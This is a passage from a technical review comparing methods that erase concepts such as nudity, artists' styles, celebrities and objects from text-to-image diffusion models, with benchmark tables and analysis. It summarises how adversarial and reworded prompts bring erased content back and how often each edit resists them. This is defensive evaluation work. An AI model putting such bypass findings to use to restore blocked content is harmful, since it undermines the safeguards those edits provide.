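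FID is also biased towards encoder edits, because an unedited U-Net can draw realistic pictures even when they no longer match the prompt. The CLIP score reflects some of this mismatch. It fell from 0.311 to 0.290 for AdvUnlearn on the encoder, and to 0.302 for ESD on the U-Net. Zhang and colleagues give no CLIP score for AdvUnlearn on the U-Net.

They also varied how many of the encoder's layers they trained. For nudity, training only the first few layers was not enough, and attack success fell as they trained more. For styles and objects, training the first layer was enough, which agrees better with the causal tracing by Basu and colleagues. AdvUnlearn on the encoder reduced attack success to 2 per cent for Van Gogh and 6 per cent for churches, while ESD on the U-Net left it at 36 and 60 per cent. The two methods differ in training as well as in the component they edit, since ESD had no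 attack prompts to learn from.

### Ordinary prompts for styles and objects

Comparisons from 2026 cover many more methods, but each method uses its own loss. Lee and colleagues compared HiRM with other edits on UnlearnCanvas, which tests removal with ordinary prompts. In this table, retention covers only concepts in the same domain as the removed one.

| Method | Part edited | Style removal | Style retention | Object removal | Object retention |
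|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Generator | 98.4% | 60.2% | 94.3% | 39.4% |
| RECE | Generator | 78.4% | 97.6% | 84.2% | 98.4% |
| ESD | Generator | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| MACE | Generator | 54.7% | 89.9% | 67.7% | 98.5% |
| SalUn | Generator | 86.3% | 90.4% | 86.9% | 96.4% |
| Concept Ablation | Generator | 60.8% | 96.0% | 46.7% | 90.1% |
| Diff-QuickFix | Encoder | 96.4% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 98.4% |
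| HiRM-R | Encoder | 95.5% | 89.3% | 93.2% | 98.2% |
| HiRM-S | Encoder | 96.2% | 92.7% | 96.2% | 97.8% |

Diff-QuickFix and HiRM-S exceed 90 per cent in every column, and HiRM-R comes within a point of doing so. Each generator edit is well below 90 per cent in at least one column, either because the target remains or because other concepts disappear with it. Diff-QuickFix, the simplest encoder edit, does about as well as HiRM-S. Changing one matrix in the encoder therefore seems to be enough to remove a style or an object that the prompt names directly.

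Lee and colleagues took the figures for UCE, ESD, SalUn and Concept Ablation from the benchmark, but ran their own tests of RECE, MACE and the encoder edits. MACE's low score for removing styles may therefore be partly due to the settings they used.

### Adversarial prompts for nudity

The results for nudity are less clear. Farashah and colleagues tested TEA and other methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using three sets of adversarial prompts. The table leaves out methods that act only during generation. The paper reports no FID for the unedited model, so the table's FIDs are useful only for comparing the methods in it.

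| Method | Part edited | Average attack success | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 92.6% | – | 31.45 |
| SPM | Generator (added modules) | 82.8% | 5.5 | 31.36 |
| Safe-CLIP | Encoder | 56.0% | 10.3 | 31.10 |
| UCE | Generator | 43.4% | 11.8 | 31.28 |
| ESD | Generator | 32.6% | 12.0 | 30.55 |
| SalUn | Generator | 4.0% | 36.4 | 28.80 |
| GLoCE | Generator (added modules) | 3.1% | 14.0 | 30.16 |
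| AdvUnlearn | Encoder | 1.4% | 14.4 | 29.17 |
| DES | Encoder | 1.2% | 14.1 | 30.48 |
| TEA | Encoder | 1.1% | 14.0 | 30.72 |

Encoder edits had the three lowest attack success rates, but the differences among them are too small to rank the methods. On MMA, 12 of the 1,000 attacks succeeded against TEA, 15 against DES and 21 against AdvUnlearn. Their CLIP scores differ more, and AdvUnlearn's is clearly the lowest. On the ordinary prompts of I2P, TEA also reduced detections of exposed body parts by more than 99 per cent, to 8.

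Editing the encoder does not guarantee resistance to attacks. Safe-CLIP fine-tunes the same network as TEA but still fails on 56 per cent of the attack prompts, more than UCE or ESD. Generator edits can also be resistant, since attacks succeed against SalUn and GLoCE only 3 to 4 per cent of the time. SalUn's resistance comes with the worst FID and CLIP score in the table, but GLoCE matches TEA's FID and has a CLIP score only about half a point lower. GLoCE's extra modules make generation about 20 per cent slower.

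In Lee and colleagues' own tests for nudity, the encoder edits had no clear advantage against attacks. These figures come from an attack that optimises its prompts against each edited model:

| Method | Part edited | Attack success | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Generator | 9.8% | 11.33 | 0.293 |
| EraseDiff | Generator | 18.3% | 8.38 | 0.307 |
| HiRM-S | Encoder | 19.0% | 6.75 | 0.306 |
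| RECE | Generator | 21.8% | 29.65 | 0.277 |
| HiRM-R | Encoder | 22.5% | 8.05 | 0.304 |
| UCE | Generator | 35.2% | 9.77 | 0.306 |
| Diff-QuickFix | Encoder | 53.5% | 6.96 | 0.289 |
| ESD | Generator | 74.7% | 3.91 | 0.313 |

HiRM-S has the best FID among the methods that keep attack success below 25 per cent, so its advantage is in retention. Diff-QuickFix did very well on UnlearnCanvas but fails on more than half of the attack prompts, so good removal with ordinary prompts is a poor predictor of how well an edit resists attacks.

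A ranking from one paper may not hold in another. UCE failed on 75.5 per cent of the MMA prompts when Farashah and colleagues tested it, but on only 11.6 per cent when Lee and colleagues did. ESD's rates were closer, at 45.6 and 57.4 per cent, so ESD was more robust than UCE in the first test and less robust in the second. Both papers used the same detector with the same threshold. Lee and colleagues had every method remove the same nine nudity terms, which may have made their version of UCE stronger. The unedited model's rates also differed (93.2 and 67.9 per cent), so something in how they generated or judged the pictures must differ too. EraseDiff's results vary even more. Its FID is among the better ones here, but Zhang and colleagues found that it produced nearly the same picture for every prompt.

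On Stable Diffusion v3.5, which has three text encoders and a diffusion transformer as its generator, the unedited model produced nudity for 42.8 per cent of the adversarial prompts. DES reduced this to 24.9 per cent and TEA to 7.5 per cent. However, TEA reduced retention more, lowering the CLIP score from 32.25 to 31.13, while DES lowered it to 32.12. Farashah and colleagues included no generator edit here because most of the available ones do not work on this architecture. The result therefore shows that an encoder edit can work with a newer generator, but not whether it works better than a generator edit.

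### Artists and celebrities

For artists, Farashah and colleagues used LPIPS, which approximates how different two pictures look to people, to measure how much an edit changes the pictures. They calculated the LPIPS distance between pictures from the original and edited models for the same prompts. The distance should be large for prompts that name the target artist and small for prompts that name other artists.

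| Method | Part edited | Van Gogh: target / others | Kelly McKernan: target / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Generator | 0.40 / 0.26 | 0.37 / 0.21 |
| UCE | Generator | 0.25 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.03 |
| GLoCE | Generator | 0.18 / 0.01 | 0.35 / 0.01 |
| AdvUnlearn | Encoder | 0.40 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.28 |
| DES | Encoder | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.28 / 0.09 |
| TEA | Encoder | 0.40 / 0.18 | 0.38 / 0.22 |

Neither edit is consistently better. For Van Gogh, TEA has the largest difference in LPIPS between the target artist and others (0.22), just ahead of UCE (0.20). For Kelly McKernan, a living illustrator, GLoCE changes pictures in her style almost as much as TEA does and leaves other artists' styles nearly untouched. LPIPS doesn't measure whether the style is gone, because a picture can change a great deal and still look like a Van Gogh.

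On Stable Diffusion v3.5, TEA did better than DES for Van Gogh because it changed the target's pictures more (a distance of 0.46, against 0.40 for DES) and other artists' pictures less (0.26 against 0.35). For McKernan, DES changed the target's pictures slightly more than TEA did (0.41 against 0.39), but it changed other artists' pictures nearly as much (0.40, against 0.30 for TEA).

GLoCE is also competitive when the removed concepts are celebrities. After each method removed five or ten people, a face-recognition program still identified them in 5.2 per cent of GLoCE's pictures and fewer than 1 per cent of TEA's. But GLoCE preserved other celebrities better, and its combined score for removal and retention was slightly higher. This is probably because GLoCE uses a separate gated module for each removed person, whereas TEA changes the encoder for every prompt.

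Some methods also score well because they sometimes draw no face, which the recognition program counts as a successful removal. For the removed celebrities, ESD drew a recognisable face in only 66 to 74 per cent of pictures, and AdvUnlearn in 71 per cent when it removed one person. TEA, UCE and GLoCE drew one in more than 96 per cent, so their low recognition rates mean that they drew someone else.

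The results were different when Farashah and colleagues let attackers use the edited model's weights to optimise prompts. After the removal of ten celebrities, this attack succeeded in 4 per cent of 50 attempts against TEA and 6 per cent against both AdvUnlearn and DES, all of which edit the encoder. Against the generator edits, it succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts for GLoCE, 76 per cent for UCE and 92 per cent for ESD. Fifty attempts are too few to rank the three encoder edits, but their lead over the generator edits is far too large to be chance. GLoCE's selectivity may be a weakness here, because a prompt that keeps the gate closed avoids the edit.

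### Training costs

Encoder edits can be very cheap, but the method matters far more than the part.

| Method | Part edited | Training or calculation | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Generator | about 2 seconds | unchanged |
| TEA | Encoder | about 5 seconds | unchanged |
| DES | Encoder | about 90 seconds | unchanged |
| GLoCE | Generator | about 2 minutes | about 1.2 times |
| ESD | Generator | about 0.7 hours | unchanged |
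| SPM | Generator | about 1.2 hours | about 1.05 times |
| AdvUnlearn | Encoder | about 15 hours | unchanged |

In these figures, compiled by Farashah and colleagues, the fastest edit changes the generator and the slowest changes the encoder. TEA and AdvUnlearn both train the encoder, but TEA needs only the encoder and a small discriminator for about 16 updates. AdvUnlearn takes 1,000 steps, and at each one it runs the U-Net and searches for a new attack prompt in 30 rounds. Zhang and colleagues report that using a single round cuts the time per step from 79 to 12 seconds but raises attack success from 21 to 29 per cent.

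Methods that don't train the U-Net also use less memory. Lee and colleagues measured 1.6 gigabytes for HiRM and Diff-QuickFix, compared with 16.3 for ESD and 19.9 for SalUn. An edit that fits on an ordinary laptop's graphics card is easier to repeat when another concept has to be removed.

### Why the place can matter

The results are mixed, and it is not obvious why the location of the edit should matter, since the encoder's output goes directly into the U-Net's cross-attention layers. The following argument is derived from the formulas for cross-attention and UCE and is not a published result.

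Within one model, multiplying the encoder's output by a matrix $P$ is equivalent to replacing every key and value matrix $W$ with $WP$. UCE replaces each original matrix $W_0$ with $W_0\,B\,A^{-1}$, where $A$ and $B$ contain only text embeddings and the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Because $A$ and $B$ are the same for every layer, UCE is equivalent to multiplying the encoder's output by $P = BA^{-1}$ and leaving the U-Net unchanged. UCE counts as a generator edit because it stores the change in the U-Net, but its weakness against attacks can't come from where the change is stored.

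When an encoder edit and a generator edit behave differently, the cause must be something other than a common linear map. The encoder's nonlinear layers are one candidate. Diff-QuickFix changes a matrix at the start of the encoder, while UCE is equivalent to applying a matrix at its end, with almost the whole encoder in between. Both remove about 94 per cent of target objects on UnlearnCanvas, but Diff-QuickFix retains 98 per cent of the other objects and UCE only 39 per cent. This difference would be expected if the nonlinear layers let an edit affect some prompts more selectively than others. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two methods also solve different least-squares problems.

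The training objective can matter just as much. Safe-CLIP and TEA both edit the text encoder and can use the same nonlinear layers, but attacks succeed 56 per cent of the time against Safe-CLIP and 1 per cent against TEA. Likewise, ESD and SalUn both retrain the U-Net, but attacks succeed 33 per cent of the time against ESD and 4 per cent against SalUn.

After a generator edit, the conditioning embedding still carries the concept, and the U-Net has to ignore it in every layer and at every denoising step. LocoEdit changes only a few layers, so the others still compute the original keys and values for "Van Gogh". An encoder edit changes the input to all of these layers at once. If it gives two prompts the same conditioning embedding, the generator can't treat them differently, whatever its weights are. Generator edits, however, can change how the network processes image features. This lets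 GLoCE respond to a concept that is forming in the image even if the prompt never named it, which no encoder edit can do.

### Prompts with several objects

FID and CLIP scores on everyday captions may miss damage to more complicated prompts. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, removed nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 17 methods or variants, then asked the edited models for harmless scenes such as "a green banana and a brown dog". Of the two benchmarks they used for such prompts, T2I-CompBench++ scores colours, shapes, textures, numbers and positions, and GenEval checks, among other things, whether two requested objects both appear. They measured removal as the share of 200 I2P prompts that no longer produced nudity. One of the methods, labelled ADV, is apparently AdvUnlearn.

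| Method | Part edited | Removal | T2I-CompBench++ score | Two objects (GenEval) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 0% | 0.321 | 0.351 | 17.87 |
| UCE | Generator | 93.5% | 0.324 | 0.268 | 18.24 |
| SPM | Generator | 59.0% | 0.322 | 0.323 | 18.04 |
| ESD | Generator | 93.0% | 0.287 | 0.240 | 17.96 |
| MACE | Generator | 89.5% | 0.267 | 0.242 | 18.82 |
| ADV | Encoder | 100% | 0.203 | 0.199 | 18.48 |
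| SalUn | Generator | 100% | 0.166 | 0.035 | 22.97 |

AdvUnlearn (ADV) lowers the model's average score on T2I-CompBench++ by 36.6 per cent, although its FID stays close to that of the unedited model. Scores for colours, positions and numbers fall by about half, and the edited model often leaves out the first object in a prompt that names several. A plausible cause is that AdvUnlearn also retrains the encoder's later layers, where Toker and colleagues found that relations between objects form.

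The retain set may be part of the problem. Each of its prompts names a single object, so nothing in the training preserves the ability to draw combinations of objects. This would explain why ADV still draws single objects as well as the unedited model in GenEval (0.931 against 0.925) but succeeds much less often with two. If so, a retain set with more complicated prompts might help. *HGSS*, a text-side correction presented in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026), is based on a similar idea, that removing a concept from a complicated prompt also has to keep the remaining attributes attached to the right objects.

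Results were even worse for harmless prompts close to nudity. Komaei Koma and colleagues rewrote the I2P prompts without the nudity, for example from "a naked man" to "a man", and scored how well the pictures matched the new prompts. ADV's score fell by 64.5 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent for ESD and 1.8 per cent for UCE.

These results don't show that encoder edits in general do more damage, because ADV is the only method in the table that edits the encoder. The study includes neither HiRM nor TEA. SalUn, a generator edit with the same removal score as ADV, does worse than ADV on both benchmarks. The benchmarks also rank ADV and ESD differently. Averaged over all of GenEval's tasks, ADV loses 10.2 per cent and ESD 11.1 per cent. But the study does show that an edited model can have an FID near the original's, which Zhang and colleagues cite as evidence of retention, and still perform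 much worse.

### Editing both parts

An encoder edit and a generator edit change separate weights, so one model can have both. Lee and colleagues combined the encoder edit HiRM-R with three generator edits on FLUX. With HiRM-R alone, 38 per cent of attacks still succeed on Ring-16, a set of adversarial prompts that differ in length from those in a second set, Ring-77.

| Generator edit | Ring-16, alone → with HiRM-R | Ring-77, alone → with HiRM-R | MMA, alone → with HiRM-R | CLIP score, alone → with HiRM-R |
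|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 41.1% → 12.6% | 32.6% → 4.2% | 7.1% → 3.3% | 0.307 → 0.306 |
| Concept Ablation | 11.6% → 3.2% | 6.3% → 2.1% | 3.2% → 4.4% | 0.302 → 0.302 |
| EraseAnything | 29.5% → 3.2% | 26.3% → 3.2% | 6.6% → 2.5% | 0.305 → 0.305 |

Combining the two edits usually blocks many more attacks than either edit alone, with almost no further loss in the CLIP score. If HiRM-R and ESD failed independently, about 16 per cent of the Ring-16 prompts would get past both (0.38 times 0.41). The actual figure is slightly lower, which suggests that the two edits have largely different weak points. The exception is Concept Ablation on MMA, where adding HiRM-R let 12 more of the 1,000 prompts through, though a change this small could be chance.

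Lee and colleagues also combined the two edits to remove different concepts, using SPEED on the U-Net to remove 50 celebrities and HiRM-S on the encoder to remove nudity. Both removals still worked. The recognition program identified the removed celebrities in 3.6 per cent of pictures, compared with 3.5 per cent for SPEED alone, and attack success on MMA fell from 3.3 per cent for HiRM-S alone to 1.7 per cent. However, attack success on Ring-77 rose from 0 to 2.1 per cent, and the FID rose from 6.75 to 7.43.

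Combining the edits did the most harm to the celebrities the model was supposed to keep. The program recognised them in 88.5 per cent of pictures with SPEED alone but in only 79.3 per cent with both edits. This is probably because SPEED's null-space restriction, $\Delta W c_j = 0$, protects the original embedding $c_j$ of each preserved concept. HiRM-S shifts those embeddings slightly, to $c_j + \delta_j$, so the SPEED edit changes their keys and values by $\Delta W \delta_j$, which need not be zero. Calculating the SPEED edit from the edited encoder's embeddings would restore the protection, but it would not undo any harm that HiRM-S itself does to those faces.

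## Does the removal hold when the prompt is reworded?

People can ask for the same thing in many ways, and an edit that blocks one wording may miss another. If the target is "dog", a prompt can still ask for one by

- using a synonym, such as "hound";
- describing it without naming it, such as "a loyal pet that barks";
- naming a more specific kind, such as "a beagle";
- stringing together words that an optimiser has found to work, whether or not they make sense to a person.

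The last of these, the adversarial prompt, is the worst case. If an unlimited search for adversarial prompts found nothing, ordinary rewordings would also fail to bring back the concept. But many tests use fixed collections of attack prompts, and an edit that blocks 99 per cent of a collection may still let through a simple description that the collection doesn't include.

### Why an encoder edit might generalise

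Paraphrases already tend to lie close together in the text encoder's output, because CLIP learned to match captions with pictures and people describe similar pictures in different words. Let $p$ be a prompt used to train the edit, $p'$ a paraphrase of it, and $\delta(p) = \tau'(p) - \tau(p)$ the change that the edit makes to the encoder's output. Then

$$\tau'(p') - \tau'(p) = \bigl(\tau(p') - \tau(p)\bigr) + \bigl(\delta(p') - \delta(p)\bigr).$$

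The paraphrase ends up near the edited prompt if the two started close together and the edit moves both by about the same amount. The same weights process both prompts, which makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Embeddings close to that of a concept's name can also produce the concept. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the embedding of "a photo of church" and generated images from the result with the unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4. An image classifier still ranked "church" among its five most likely labels for 91 per cent of the images at a noise ratio of 0.3, and for 54 per cent at 0.5. With the prompt "nudity", 91 of 100 images were still unsafe at 0.3, and 48 of 100 at 0.5. An edit that targets only the exact embedding of the name therefore leaves many others that still produce the concept.

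None of this favours encoder edits in particular. UCE's new matrices also map nearby embeddings to similar outputs, and in the worked example they missed most of the Van Gogh paraphrase because its embedding was not near the name's. An encoder edit has an advantage only if it changes how the layers combine words into a meaning, so that a description and a name lead to the same harmless output. The edit's location within the encoder also matters. When Kumari and colleagues edited only the word embeddings, the removal failed even on small misspellings.

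The removal may also fail on paraphrases, because CLIP's training compares a picture only with the vector at the end-of-prompt marker. Two paraphrases can match there and still differ in the other 76 vectors, which the image generator also receives. Attention spreads the concept over those vectors.

### Training on every word

TEA trains on every word of a prompt because the words around the concept's name can also carry information about it. In CLIP, only the words after the name do. In "a nude woman in a forest", an example from Farashah and colleagues, the vectors for "woman" and "forest" carry information about "nude". They don't in "a woman in a forest, nude", where "nude" comes last. Sometimes a whole sentence describes the concept, so there is no particular word to edit.

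When Farashah and colleagues restricted TEA's adversarial loss to the words for nudity, the average attack success rate rose from 1.14 to 11.76 per cent. Most of the increase came from the MMA prompts. The rate rose from 2.2 to 7.0 per cent on the P4D prompts and stayed at zero on the Ring-A-Bell prompts. Applying the loss to every word worsens image quality somewhat, raising FID from 42.9 to 46.5 on 1,000 COCO captions.

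TEA's usual anchors mention clothes. When the anchors were instead made by deleting the words for nudity, average attack success rose only to 2.50 per cent, so the encoder has not simply learned to add clothes. Farashah and colleagues attribute the small rise to anchors that are still ambiguous, such as "a woman taking a bath".

I2P is the closest thing to a test of ordinary wording, because its prompts come from real users. On I2P, TEA reduced exposed body parts by more than 99 per cent, the most of any method that Farashah and colleagues tested. It removed male nudity about as well as female nudity, although most of its training prompts describe women. The edit's effect therefore extends beyond the phrases it was trained on.

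I2P results can't show which kinds of rewording TEA handles, because nobody has sorted the I2P prompts by whether they name nudity, use a synonym or only hint at it. An edit that made the model bad at drawing people would also score well on I2P. AdvUnlearn, another encoder edit, removed nudity from every I2P picture that Komaei Koma and colleagues tested, but it did badly on harmless versions of the same prompts.

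The Ring-A-Bell attack prompts that Farashah and colleagues print for Stable Diffusion v3.5 are fluent sentences, one of them about an artist's sketch of a woman sunbathing topless, though all contain an explicit word such as "nudity" or "topless". Before any edit, 38.0 per cent of the Ring-A-Bell prompts produced nudity in this model. TEA reduced this to 6.3 per cent, but DES, which also edits the encoder, reduced it only to 32.9 per cent. Editing the encoder therefore does not guarantee that the removal will hold for longer, more natural sentences.

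TEA has been tested on attack prompts and on a mixed collection of user prompts, but not separately on synonyms or on descriptions that avoid the concept's name. There is even less evidence on whether encoder edits for styles and objects hold when the prompt is reworded, because the prompts in UnlearnCanvas name the target directly.

### Varying the context around a name

Pham and colleagues tested rewording more systematically, but for generator edits. Their method, Diversified Unlearning, is an addition to existing methods that replaces the single keyword with a set of prompts. To remove the actor Henry Cavill, it trains on "a photo of Henry Cavill waving" and similar prompts, each paired with the same scene for an anchor, such as "a photo of a man waving". Write $x$ for the context, $x{+}t$ for the prompt with the target and $x{+}a$ for the prompt with the anchor. The loss that removes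 the target is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tau(x{+}t)) - \epsilon^*(z_t, \tau(x{+}a)) \rVert^2 .$$

The two prompts differ only in the person, so training is less likely to change how the model draws waving. A language model writes 20 prompts per concept, and a recognition program checks that the unedited model reliably draws the target from each. Concept Ablation already trained on 200 varied prompts in 2023, so the idea is less new than Pham and colleagues suggest, but they do show what it adds to several methods.

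All five of their main base methods edit the generator. AP, AGE, ACE and ESD retrain the U-Net, while UCE makes a closed-form edit. The table shows each method with and without the addition. For celebrities, a vision-language model scored how closely the people in the pictures resembled the real ones, from 0 to 100. For objects, an image classifier checked whether the object was among its five most likely labels.

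| Base method | Ten removed celebrities (lower is better) | Other celebrities (higher is better) | Five objects removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.5 → 2.8 | 31.4 → 24.4 | 88.7% → 90.5% | 82.7% → 80.6% |
| ESD | 11.8 → 5.5 | 31.7 → 46.2 | 75.4% → 82.1% | 63.4% → 91.2% |
| AP | 13.6 → 6.1 | 15.0 → 51.2 | 82.9% → 83.6% | 78.0% → 92.2% |
| AGE | 18.8 → 12.6 | 7.0 → 12.6 | 64.5% → 95.4% | 93.5% → 76.1% |
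| ACE | 29.5 → 13.5 | 76.7 → 75.1 | 82.9% → 88.8% | 75.3% → 56.8% |

Removal improved in all ten comparisons, but retention fell in five of them. Only ESD and AP improved in every column. (AGE with the addition has exactly the same score, 12.59, for removed and for other celebrities, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

The gains for nudity were also uneven. On I2P, the number of exposed body parts fell for four methods (from 377 to 212 for ESD, 355 to 172 for AP, 300 to 244 for AGE and 253 to 196 for UCE) but rose from 39 to 49 for ACE. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of layers, because Pham and colleagues trained the cross-attention layers for this test, while earlier work usually trained the other layers.

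The results for objects also show how much context alone matters. From plain prompts such as "image of a cassette player", ESD removed the object in 93 per cent of pictures, but when the prompt placed the object in a scene or specified a camera distance, it succeeded in only 64 to 77 per cent. With the addition, the pattern reversed, and ESD removed the object in 81 to 89 per cent of pictures from the longer prompts but only 69 per cent from the plain ones. AP behaved the same way. Both methods worked best on prompts like those in their training, so training on varied contexts should also include the bare name. UCE hardly depended on context, removing the object in 86 to 93 per cent of pictures for every type of prompt.

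UCE needed a different version of the addition, because erasing whole prompts with it also erased what they share, such as "waving". Pham and colleagues instead mix the vectors of the target's name with those of related terms, such as "a man" or "an actor", at a ratio of 999 to 1. The mixed vector is almost the same as the old one, so it hardly widens the description of the concept. When they used random noise in place of the related terms, the celebrities were removed about equally well (a score of 2.85, against 2.83 with related terms), and others survived better (37.0 against 24.4). The improvement for UCE therefore doesn't seem to come from the meaning of the added terms.

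### Descriptions that avoid the name

Pham and colleagues also removed the video game character Mario and tried to get him back with a prompt describing a short, stocky Italian plumber with a red hat, a moustache and blue overalls, in the Mushroom Kingdom and in Nintendo's style. They generated 200 pictures from this prompt, each with different starting noise. The scores again measure resemblance from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

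| Base method | Mario by name | Mario by name, with another character | Description without the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.6 → 8.4 | 17.3 → 33.1 | 77.3 → 84.6 |
| ESD | 9.8 → 0.5 | 17.9 → 6.0 | 48.5 → 59.1 |
| AP | 6.1 → 3.3 | 15.1 → 5.1 | 38.1 → 33.8 |
| AGE | 7.4 → 3.9 | 11.9 → 6.9 | 15.4 → 9.4 |
| ACE | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1.4 → 5.3 |

UCE had almost removed Mario when the prompt named him, but the description brought back a close likeness. Diversified Unlearning made this problem worse for UCE, ESD and ACE. The paper's main text reports the description test only for AP, one of the two methods that improved. The results are probably mixed because the training prompts vary the context but always contain the name, so they don't train the model to handle descriptions without it, such as "a plumber in blue overalls".

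ACE shows that a generator edit can hold when the prompt describes a character instead of naming it. It scored only 1.4 without the addition, and other characters remained recognisable, with a score of 89. But this test covers only one character and one description, and the comparison doesn't include an encoder edit. Pham and colleagues added their method to AdvUnlearn for removing objects, which raised the share of other objects kept from 60 to 92 per cent, but they don't state whether they edited the encoder or the U-Net.

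TICoE, a method that edits the U-Net, tries to cover the gaps between different wordings. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, had a language model write several prompts for a concept. Let $c_1, \dots, c_N$ be their embeddings. At each training step, the method erases a random mixture of them:

$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i c_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1 .$$

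The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are non-negative and add up to one. All of the distribution's parameters equal $1/T$, where $T$ is a temperature. Under this formula, the weights are nearly equal at low temperatures and a few prompts dominate at high ones, although Li and colleagues describe the opposite effect.

Such a mixture always stays between the prompts on the list. Mixtures of $N$ prompts can vary in at most $N-1$ directions, while a conditioning embedding in Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 77 × 768 dimensions. Li and colleagues can add a little noise to widen the region, but their example prompts for "church" ("gothic church", "ancient stone church", "church tower") all contain that word. A description such as "a building where Christians worship" might still lie outside the region.

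Translating a prompt also replaces the concept's name. The examples in all of these papers are in English, so they don't show whether the edits work in other languages. Stable Diffusion was trained mainly on English captions, so even the unedited model may not draw the concept from a foreign name. A fair test would therefore start with foreign names that the unedited model can draw.

### More specific kinds and attributes

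The Side Effect Evaluation benchmark tests whether a removed concept returns when the prompt is more specific, and whether the removal damages related concepts. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They took 79 kinds of object from COCO and grouped them into 11 categories, such as vehicles and food. Each prompt names one object and can add a size, a colour and a material. Each attribute has three possible values or can be left out, which gives $4^3 = 64$ prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. The model generates four images for each prompt.

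Saha and colleagues compared five generator edits and AdvUnlearn, using each method's default settings, so they presumably edited the text encoder for AdvUnlearn. The figures below are based on a CLIP classifier's output, and three other models gave similar results for every column they were also used for.

| Method | Target and its variants still drawn | "Vehicle" removed, vehicles still drawn | "Kitchen" removed, kitchen objects still drawn | Other concepts kept | Attribute on the wrong object |
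|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.7% | 95.7% | 94.5% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 94.2% | 63.1% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 95.4% | 62.3% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 91.6% | 58.9% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 94.8% | 65.7% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 94.0% | 66.1% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 93.2% | 64.9% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

Removing a general term has little effect on prompts for the specific things it covers. After "vehicle" was removed, prompts for cars or large trucks worked almost as well as before. In 7 of the 11 categories, all six edited models still drew the removed category in more than 80 per cent of pictures. AdvUnlearn did no better than the generator edits, so these results give no sign that editing the encoder removes subtypes more effectively.

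One reason is probably that the model learned "car" directly from captions about cars, so it can draw a car without relying on the word "vehicle". AdvUnlearn's retain set of phrases about COCO objects may also hinder the removal. Unless Saha and colleagues filtered the set for each target, training would have preserved cars while removing vehicles.

Adding attributes to a prompt that still named the target also weakened the removal. In an example from Saha and colleagues, all the methods removed "bird" but still drew "a red bird". The more attributes the prompt added, the more often the target came back. AdvUnlearn and RECE did best, but the target still appeared in about a quarter of their pictures.

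Saha and colleagues tried to close these gaps by also removing all 63 variants that describe an object with added attributes. Removing the variants one after another worked much better than removing them all in a single edit, after which the models still drew couches and teddy bears. With this approach, someone who wants to remove "vehicle" would have to list the cars, buses and trucks, then the variants of each.

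The last column of the table covers prompts with two objects, such as a wooden bench and a bird, after "bench" was removed. The edited models often drew a wooden bird. The second object took on the first object's attribute in 35 per cent of the unedited model's pictures and in 52 to 61 per cent of the edited models' pictures. Attention maps for the bench example show that "wooden" now acts on the region where the bird appears. AdvUnlearn's rate again fell among those of the generator edits, near the upper end.

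This doesn't necessarily mean the edits damage the model's ability to match attributes with objects. The prompt still describes something wooden, and once the bench is gone, the bird is the only object left. Comparing the edited models with an unedited model given "something wooden and a bird" would separate the two explanations, but Saha and colleagues don't include such a test.

### Removing too much

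An edit can also damage concepts it was not meant to remove. The unedited model drew other concepts correctly in 92 per cent of the Side Effect Evaluation pictures, compared with 53 to 67 per cent for the edited models. The damage was greatest for concepts close to the target. After the removal of "blue couch", for example, none of the methods could draw a blue chair. AdvUnlearn kept 55 per cent of other concepts, about as many as MACE and ESD and fewer than UCE.

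After editing with any of the six methods, the model therefore still draws a red bird but no longer draws a blue chair. A wider edit would catch more rewordings but probably also remove more related concepts that should stay, because closeness in the text encoder's output doesn't show which related prompts count as the target. Pham and colleagues give the example of "man" and "woman", whose embeddings overlap because both concepts include faces and bodies, so removing "man" also makes the model worse at drawing women.

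Which related concepts an edit damages depends on how the method represents the concept being removed. Li and colleagues warn that reference pictures can help an edit cover different wordings but may also make it remove things that merely look similar. For example, a model edited to remove guns should still be able to draw a camera. TICoE therefore analyses the reference pictures at three scales to identify which features belong to the gun itself. Li and colleagues also propose a separate score for similar-looking or related things, because most COCO captions have little to do with the removed concept.

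These tests cover other objects and people, but not harmless senses of the same word. Such senses are hard to separate in CLIP because each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The vector for "nude" is therefore identical in "a nude woman" and "a nude lipstick", and only the vectors after it differ. An edit that changes this vector in one prompt also changes it in the other, whether the new weights are in the encoder or in UCE's key and value matrices.

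TEA's training includes the vector for "nude" in prompts about nudity. Its preservation loss covers only anchors, which don't contain the word, so nothing in the training directly protects "nude lipstick". A gate that uses the whole prompt, like the one in Concept Pinpoint Eraser, might learn to distinguish the lipstick from nudity. In T5, the vector for "nude" also depends on the word after it, so an encoder edit could learn to change that vector before "woman" but not before "lipstick".

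## Does an edited encoder work in other image generators?

Many image generators use the same text encoder, so one edited encoder might remove a concept from all of them. Fuchi and Takagi suggest that reusing the encoder might be a better way to transfer a removal to other models than using SPM's modules, which attach to the U-Net.

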